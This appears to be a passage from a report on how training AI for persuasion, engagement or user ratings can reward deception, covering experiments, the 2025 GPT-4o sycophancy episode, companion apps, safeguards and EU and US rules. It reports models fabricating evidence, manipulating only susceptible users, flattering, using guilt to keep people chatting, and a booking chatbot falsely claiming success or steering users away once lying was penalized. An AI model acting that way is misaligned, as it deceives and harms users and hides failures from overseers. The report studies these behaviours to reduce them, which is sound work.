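| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 / 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 / 2.60 |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.69 | 30.01 / 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 / 24.97 |
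| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 6.97 / 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 / 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 / 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 / 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 / 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 / 5.53 |

El and Zou report that misconduct rose in 9 of 10 cases, which matches the table if each behaviour in each model counts as one case. But most of the increases are small, and they depend on how the simulated audience is described. When the researchers described people by age, sex, education, income and urban or rural home instead of by a biography, only 13 of the 20 rates rose. Populist language and misrepresentation in sales still rose every time, while the other three behaviours rose in some runs and fell in others.

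The paper's most dramatic figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's rate fell by 28.9% with the same training method, so the average for the two models rose only from 4.7% to 5.2%. "Disinformation" here means any number that does not appear in the source. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78, a real but minor error. The check for populism looked for charged phrases such as "take back", which need not be deceptive.

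The abstract also pairs gains and harms from different training runs. For sales, the 6.3% gain comes from Llama trained with the first method, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from the second method. For elections, the 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populism come from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4 points. Only the social media figures come from a single run. All the gains are measured in simulated choices rather than actual sales or votes. A 6.3% gain means that the trained model's pitch beat the untrained model's in 56.3% of those choices.

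After training, Llama's sales pitches won more often, but Qwen's hardly did. Even so, the number of Qwen's pitches with misrepresentations rose from about 9 to between 13 and 15. With numbers this small, the rise could be chance, and there is no sign that it helped Qwen win. In one misrepresentation, a pitch written after training with the second method described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description never mentioned the material.

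Real people also preferred Llama's new pitches. In a test with 38 participants and 49 products, they chose the trained model's text over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the rate in the simulation. The result is a little less certain than El and Zou's significance test suggests, because that test treats the choices as independent even though each person made about 24 of them. The experiment also doesn't show whether people preferred the misleading pitches in particular.

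### Fabricated evidence in simulated trials

A model can invent facts more or less freely in a sales pitch, which makes fabrication hard to measure. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, avoided this problem by giving their models a fixed list of evidence. The models played the prosecutor in criminal cases tried at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. In each game, the prosecutor had three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger model, and the reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's stated probability of conviction rose.

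Against a stubborn juror who started at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37 to 86 points for an 8-billion-parameter model. Fabricated claims increased from about one per game to more than six. After training, the models also fabricated more when persuading a buyer to view a house and when giving nutrition advice, neither of which they had trained on.

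An analysis of 8,800 games suggests why. The tactics most strongly linked to a larger rise included fabrication, misrepresentation and pressuring the juror to change their belief, but also some legitimate ones, such as logical argument. The reward did not depend on whether a tactic was legitimate, so training could favour whichever was easiest to discover.

Some of the fabrication was probably not deliberate. When Wei and colleagues separately asked the models whether the invented claims were true, the models accepted some of them. As training continued, the models also became worse at recognizing the same set of fabrications. This may partly explain why chatbots trained to persuade also become less accurate with real participants.

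The game had no defence lawyer to challenge the prosecutor. Fabrication would probably backfire more in a real courtroom or election campaign, where an opponent can dispute false claims, but advertisements and private chats often have no such opponent.

### Manipulating only susceptible users

A chatbot can also learn to treat people differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. The original model almost always gave responsible advice, but within a few rounds of training it began to encourage the harmful behavior.

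The researchers then changed the mix of users so that most rewarded responsible advice and only 2% rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage the 2% and kept giving everyone else good advice. It could identify the 2% from their background descriptions, which portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It still targeted them when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

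Checks based on averages can easily miss this. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has about a 13% chance of seeing none from the susceptible 2%. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original model.

In another setting, a chatbot tried to book a trip with software that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users rated the chatbot poorly when it admitted the problem, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded.

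Williams and colleagues designed the susceptible users to reward harmful encouragement, so their experiment shows what training does if such users exist but doesn't measure how common they are. They argue that a small minority is plausible, and the effect occurs even when only a small minority of users are susceptible.

### What real users reward

Ratings from real users give some support to this assumption. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. Two of the paper's authors work for Anthropic. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

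Among more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Users can give a thumbs-down only for harm they notice. They gave lower ratings when they showed signs of regret, for example after sending a message that Claude had written for them, but above-average ratings when they had apparently adopted a false belief.

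Models trained on preferences do not necessarily become more harmful. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers did not much change how often the chosen answer was potentially harmful. The raw ratings favoured such answers, but the reward model favoured them little, if at all.

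Much sycophancy also appears before a model learns from preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it at each stage of training in three open models. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models had already acquired most of it by predicting ordinary text and imitating example answers. These models learned from published datasets rather than from their own users' ratings, so the study doesn't show what happens when a company gives its users' ratings a lot of weight.

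### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

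Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested a handful on some ChatGPT users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to the chatbot each day when they used it.

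The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. But OpenAI's other evaluations looked good, and its launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company relied on the favorable evaluations and finished releasing HH on April 25.

Complaints began right away. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". According to OpenAI, the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's instructions on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

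The A/B tests accurately measured what users liked, and users liked flattery, at least for a while. But users' preferences between answers and their return visits don't measure whether the advice was good. The people who complained online were not a random sample, so many users may have kept enjoying the update until OpenAI withdrew it.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release even when A/B results look good, and to give more weight to its expert testers. But its chief executive said the version it restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones. It did not release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August.

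Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that *The New York Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The crises can't all be due to an update that lasted a few days, and the reporting can't show how many would have happened without the chatbot. But some users were clearly relying on it at moments when its agreement was dangerous.

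The commercial pressure continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with people. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by year's end.

### Companions tuned to keep people talking

Some companion apps directly optimize for longer conversations. Chai Research runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model on its users' conversations, partly by treating a reply as engaging if the user kept talking afterwards. The company then used the reward model to choose among several draft replies, as in the political persuasion experiments.

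In A/B tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer and increased the share of users who came back by more than 30%. Chai planned to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations, which would create a closed loop. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper from the company, also compares chatbots by retention and time spent.

These results show that training for retention works, but not how it works. A chatbot might keep people talking by being entertaining or by making it awkward to leave, and both would score equally well. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) gives examples of the second method. The researchers said goodbye to chatbots on six companion apps, including Character.ai and Talkie, and examined 1,200 replies. Some chatbots implied that the user's departure would hurt them, pressed the user with questions, or ignored the goodbye.

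Rewarding a chatbot for continued conversation would strengthen all of these tactics. However, the chatbot could also have learned them from fiction or been instructed to play a clingy character, so its replies alone are not proof that training for retention produced them.

Even training a chatbot to be warmer can make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmer models gave wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often than the original models. The difference grew to 11 points when the user had stated a false belief. A company that rewards warmth because it brings users back may therefore also make its chatbot more likely to agree with their mistakes, even if it never rewards agreement.

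### Small models, simulated users and reversible errors

The experiments that most clearly show training causing deception used small models. A larger model might have enough good arguments to win without making any up. But Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour increase in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and GPT-4o was one of the leading models of its time. Training can still reward a larger model for misleading people, though size may change how often it needs to do so to win.

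The simulated audiences are a more serious limitation. A simulated shopper can't return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications. In the retail experiments described earlier, AI-written text led to fewer returns.

Whether training encourages deception depends a lot on when the system measures success. If a seller counts returned products against an advertisement, training can favour accuracy. But people usually click or give a thumbs-up before anyone discovers that a claim is false, and a voter may never find out.

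OpenAI's quick reversal shows that a company can correct a blatant error. It is less reassuring about subtle errors, because the version OpenAI went back to was also sycophantic, and the company kept it for months. If a chatbot manipulated only 2% of its users, and they liked what they heard, there might be no outcry to prompt a reversal.

### Do truthful instructions or mixed rewards help?

Instructions alone offer little protection. El and Zou had already told their models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. Wei and colleagues gave theirs a full list of acceptable and unacceptable tactics. Before training, the list reduced the number of unacceptable tactics per game by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one, but the benefit faded as the models learned what persuaded the juror. Sometimes a model correctly identified the unacceptable tactics in its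 written reasoning, then used them in its argument anyway.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each unacceptable tactic:

reward = rise in the juror's belief − 0.3 × number of unacceptable tactics

Belief was measured from 0 to 1, so with the penalty a tactic was worth using only if it raised the probability of conviction by more than 30 percentage points. After training, the two models used 57% and 55% fewer of these tactics, and their persuasive power grew by about a quarter. Training without the penalty had increased it by about three quarters in the smaller model and more than doubled it in the larger one. Starting with examples of honest arguments from a stronger model improved both results. A sender can therefore make persuasion more honest, but has to give up part of the gain in persuasive power.

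The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced false claims. A model trained to recognize fabrications became nearly perfect at spotting them but still used unacceptable tactics about as often as before.

A penalty also applies only to behavior the judge detects. Williams and colleagues had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk people out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety examples to the therapy chatbot's training did little to reduce its harmful encouragement, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. The examples did improve its scores on standard tests, which made it look safer than it was.

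Combining several rewards does not guarantee that a model will avoid sycophancy, since GPT-4o's training already did this. The balance between the rewards matters, and adding another signal can shift it. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its level before preference training. To apply it, a developer has to identify when the user is wrong, which is much easier for a mathematics problem than for a question about politics or a relationship.

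## Which safeguards fit a system that tests content on people?

A penalty in the training reward reduces only the tactics that the judge can detect, so a sender also needs controls at other stages. The table lists the main ones for a system in which AI writes variants, tests them on people and learns from the results.

| Step | What the sender can control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
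| Generation | The facts, topics and personal data the model may use | The model invents a claim |
| Test audience | Consent, an opt-out, exclusion of children | Susceptible people are hard to identify |
| Measurement | Longer tests, limits on side effects, surveys | Nobody measures the harm |
| Approval | A reviewer who can reject a winner | There are too many variants to read |
| Retraining | How often the model learns from new results | Small changes add up |
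| Records | Every variant, its audience, its result and who approved it | Nobody examines the records |

Human approval is manageable if reviewers concentrate on the variants that most people will see. Nobody can carefully read 1,000 variants a day, but if ten of them will get 90% of the views, one person can check those ten. The reviewer also needs the authority to block a variant. At OpenAI, staff objected to the flattering ChatGPT update, but the company gave more weight to its good test results.

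Records let people find mistakes years later. Outside researchers discovered Upworthy's caching fault only because the company kept the number of views for every variant. In an AI loop, similar records would show whether false claims became more common from one round to the next.

### Keeping some people out of the loop

A holdout is a randomly chosen group that a company keeps on an older version for months while everyone else gets the winners of successive tests. It can reveal slow effects that a two-week test misses.

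Google's search advertising team used long experiments to study "ads blindness", people's tendency to ignore ads after seeing too many poor ones. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes the method. Google shows two random groups different numbers of ads for a long period, then shows both groups the same ads. If the group that saw more ads now clicks less than the other, its members have learned to ignore them.

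As a hypothetical example, suppose that adding ads immediately raises total ad clicks by 10%, but users gradually become 15% less likely to click on any ad they see. A short test would measure only the initial increase, so the change would look successful, even though total clicks would eventually fall to 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 times their original level, a drop of 6.5%.

After these studies, Google halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages, according to the team's research paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*. *Focus on the Long-term*, a 2022 blog post about the research, explains that fewer ads earned less at first but more in the long run. YouTube had made a similar choice when it accepted a 20% fall in views to optimize watch time.

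Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* that the music service Pandora ran an even longer test. It divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups, which heard different numbers of ads for 21 months. The ads reduced listening three times as much as a one-month test would have suggested.

In both cases, the harm eventually cost the company money. A holdout that measures only usage would not reveal compulsive use, because people who can't stop also keep coming back. It also can't measure effects that reach everyone, such as politicians writing angrier posts to suit a feed's ranking.

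Small companies may not have enough users for a holdout. Suppose that half of a service's users return each month and the company wants to detect a fall of half a percentage point. A small holdout compared with a much larger audience needs about

8 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.005² = 80,000 people

The factor is 8 instead of the usual 16 because nearly all the random error comes from the smaller group. A service with eight million users would have to hold out 1% of them, but one with 200,000 would have to hold out at least 40%.

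### Guardrail metrics and surveys

A guardrail metric is a measure that a winning variant may not worsen by more than a set amount. A shop that optimizes sales might limit how much returns, complaints and cancelled subscriptions can rise.

Guardrails work poorly for rare harms. If one recipient in 1,000 complains and the shop wants to detect a 10% rise in complaints, the usual formula requires about 1.6 million people per variant. A test with 50,000 per variant would nearly always miss such a rise, so a rule that blocks only variants with a "significant" increase in complaints would let nearly all of these variants through. A stricter rule approves a variant only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies within the allowed limit. Under this rule, variants in small tests are blocked instead of approved, which is safer but also blocks many harmless variants.

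Adding more guardrails also increases false alarms. If a harmless variant has a 5% chance of setting off each of ten unrelated guardrails, it has a 40% chance of setting off at least one. A variant can also do a little damage while staying within every limit. Fifty winners that each reduce the number of returning users by 0.2% would together reduce it by about 9.5%. A holdout would detect this loss, so guardrails and holdouts work best together.

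Some harms don't show up in behaviour, so a platform may also need to ask people what they think of its content. Few users answer surveys, but a model can learn to predict what the others would have answered. The platform then adds this prediction to its objective:

score = predicted engagement + w × predicted satisfaction

The weight w sets how much engagement the platform will give up for satisfaction. Surveys can detect regret but not successful deception, since people who believe something false a chatbot told them may rate the conversation highly. Ranking by stated preferences can also hide opposing views, as it did in the Twitter study.

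### Checking facts twice and retraining slowly

A factual check before release can fail if the false drafts it misses are more likely to win the test. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 drafts contain a false claim, and that an automated checker catches 24 of them without rejecting any accurate drafts. That leaves 970 accurate drafts and 6 false ones, so about 0.6% are false. But if a false draft is five times as likely to win the test as an accurate one, 3% of the winners will contain false claims, the same share as before the check. The sender should check the winners again, preferably with a different method, because the same checker would probably make the same mistakes.

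Slower retraining gives people more time to notice a problem. In the earlier example, the share of exaggerated drafts doubled in about 20 rounds. A system that retrains daily would reach that point in three weeks, while one that retrains monthly would take nearly two years. But a slower system can fall behind readers' tastes in headlines, which can change within a month. One compromise is to frequently update the model that predicts clicks, as Baidu does, but to retrain the writing model only after it passes a fixed set of tests for accuracy and flattery.

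### The Facebook emotion experiment

In June 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* set off a public argument about whether companies need consent to test content on people. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, had studied 689,003 Facebook users over one week in January 2012. Facebook hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some posts containing negative words from another. It hid a similar share of posts at random from control groups. Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

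When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in people's own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in 1,000. The average participant wrote about 180 words that week, so that is one fewer positive word every five or six weeks. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. Word counts are a crude measure of mood, since people may just match their friends' tone. The researchers argued that imitation could not explain everything, because people also used more positive words when they saw fewer negative posts.

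*Emotional Contagion*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes the two main criticisms of the study. Participants had consented only to Facebook's standard terms, and the study had no meaningful outside ethics review. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its review board did not need to oversee an experiment that Facebook ran for its own purposes.

The journal did not retract the paper. *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, by the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, noted that the Common Rule, the main US policy on human research, did not bind a private company like Facebook. But Verma was concerned that the data collection might not have fully respected informed consent and the right to opt out. According to *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*, Kramer said that the effect was the smallest that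 could be detected statistically, and that the benefits of the research may not have justified the anxiety it caused.

Defenders pointed out that Facebook's feed always hides some posts, and that a change affects people whether or not anyone measures it. People sometimes object to a test that compares two policies but would accept either policy if a company imposed it on everyone. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer calls this the "A/B illusion." By this argument, banning the test would leave users just as exposed to such changes, and the company would know less about their effects.

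The argument is convincing when a company doesn't know which of two acceptable versions is better, but weaker when it suspects that one version will make people feel worse, as it did in this experiment. A tiny average effect also doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people who were already depressed, and the paper did not report results for them.

A sensible rule would match the safeguard to the risk. Routine tests could rely on a clear notice and a permanent opt-out, because asking for consent before every headline test would be impractical and people would soon click "agree" without reading. Tests designed to change mood, health decisions or votes would need explicit consent or independent review. This rule is harder to apply to a closed-loop system, because perhaps nobody will know in advance that the next variant works by frightening people. The sender would have to classify the system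 by what it can learn as well as by what its designers intend.

### Europe's rules on political advertising and platforms

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 10, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Political ads must carry a label and disclose who paid for them, how much they cost and whether the sender used targeting. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) notes that the rules cover any political ad shown in the EU, wherever the sponsor is based. Senders may use personal data to target online political ads only if people provided the data themselves and explicitly agreed to that use. They may not profile people by sensitive traits such as religion or political opinion.

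Google and Meta, the two largest sellers of online ads, left the EU political ad market instead of complying with its rules. PPC Land's *Extensive regulation kills digital political advertising in EU* reports that Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties". It stopped delivering these ads in the EU on October 6, 2025.

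The withdrawal ended paid political A/B tests on those platforms in the EU, but candidates can still post there for free. It is less clear which disclosure rules would apply if a campaign had AI write many of these posts and learned from the reactions. EPD, a network of democracy organizations, criticizes the regulation for being vague about influencers and in-house advertising services. It thinks the platforms' withdrawal has damaged the regulation's relevance the most.

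The EU's cases against TikTok and Meta over addictive design are based on the Digital Services Act, which also bans online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The largest platforms must also assess their risks and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. These duties apply to platforms, so they don't cover a campaign that runs its own testing loop by email.

### The EU AI Act

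The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2, 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique substantially impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

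The ban does not require intent. This matters for a closed loop because, as the European Commission's guidelines on the ban recognize, a system may learn to manipulate or deceive through reinforcement learning even if nobody wants it to. However, the guidelines exclude lawful persuasion, ordinary advertising and manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm. A therapy chatbot that learned to encourage drug use would probably fall under the ban. A sales system that learned to make up a silicone watch case probably would not, although consumer law might still apply. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the threshold is high and partly subjective. It is especially hard to apply to false political messages, because someone would have to show that a changed vote caused significant harm.

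The Act's transparency duties took effect on August 2, 2026, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Providers must ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious. AI-generated content must carry marks that software can detect, and systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to add them. Senders must also visibly label deepfakes, which can include an AI image that makes a product look better than it is. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

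AI-written text needs a visible label only if it informs the public about a matter of public interest. Even then, the sender can leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) states that automated review doesn't count, that human review must include fact-checking, and that any substantive AI edit after approval cancels the exemption. If a closed loop keeps rewriting an approved article, the article would therefore need a label or human approval of each new version. Ordinary advertising text needs no visible label unless it makes claims about subjects such as health or sustainability.

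Readers also can't tell from a label that they are in a test or that the message outperformed 1,000 others. Warnings did not remove the advantage of personality-tailored ads, so a label may not weaken the message either.

The Act sets stronger requirements for AI systems intended to influence how people vote, which it classifies as high-risk. This category excludes tools whose output voters don't see directly, such as campaign planning software. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and allow human oversight, which would cover several steps of the testing loop. In July 2026, the EU postponed these requirements from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

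### US federal and state rules

US law mostly targets particular kinds of deception. The Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading advertisements whether a person or an AI wrote them, but its powers cover commerce, not election messages. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on robocalls with artificial voices, including the need for prior consent, apply to AI-generated voices. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write special rules for AI because the existing ban on fraudulently posing as a candidate or party applies to any technology.

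Some states go further. Since 2019 California has banned people from using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. A New York law signed in December 2025 requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers. But the First Amendment limits how states can regulate political content, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes for violating it.

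These rules cover false claims and hidden identities, but none of them requires a company to tell people about a test, keep a holdout group or check what an automated loop has learned. An openly labelled chatbot that uses accurate but one-sided arguments would comply with all of them.

### Speech, public health and small firms

Persuasion is a normal part of politics, and a broad ban on manipulative messages would let officials decide which arguments are too effective. The AI Act's high threshold reduces this danger but also misses many smaller harms. Requirements to keep records or run holdouts threaten free expression less, because they don't depend on what a message says. But even disclosure rules can reduce lawful speech. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU in response to such rules, and Meta's ban also covers ads about social issues, so it affects charities as well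 as parties.

Testing also helps people promote good causes. In *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (2022), Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 22 text reminders on 689,693 Walmart pharmacy patients, about as many people as in the Facebook experiment. The reminders raised flu vaccination by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The most effective one told patients that a vaccine was "waiting for you", and neither experts nor the public had predicted that it would do best. A rule that made such tests impractical would leave health agencies guessing which messages work. The same method could also find the most effective message against vaccination, so the purpose of a test matters as well as its procedure.

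Large firms can bear compliance costs more easily, and only they have enough users to measure rare harms. Requiring every sender to run its own holdout would therefore favour Google over a local newspaper. The EU has extended some simplified AI Act rules to mid-sized companies, but a small publisher would still have too few readers to measure rare harms. Small senders could instead pool their results or rely on an independent tester, and regulators could reserve the most demanding requirements for systems that reach millions of people.
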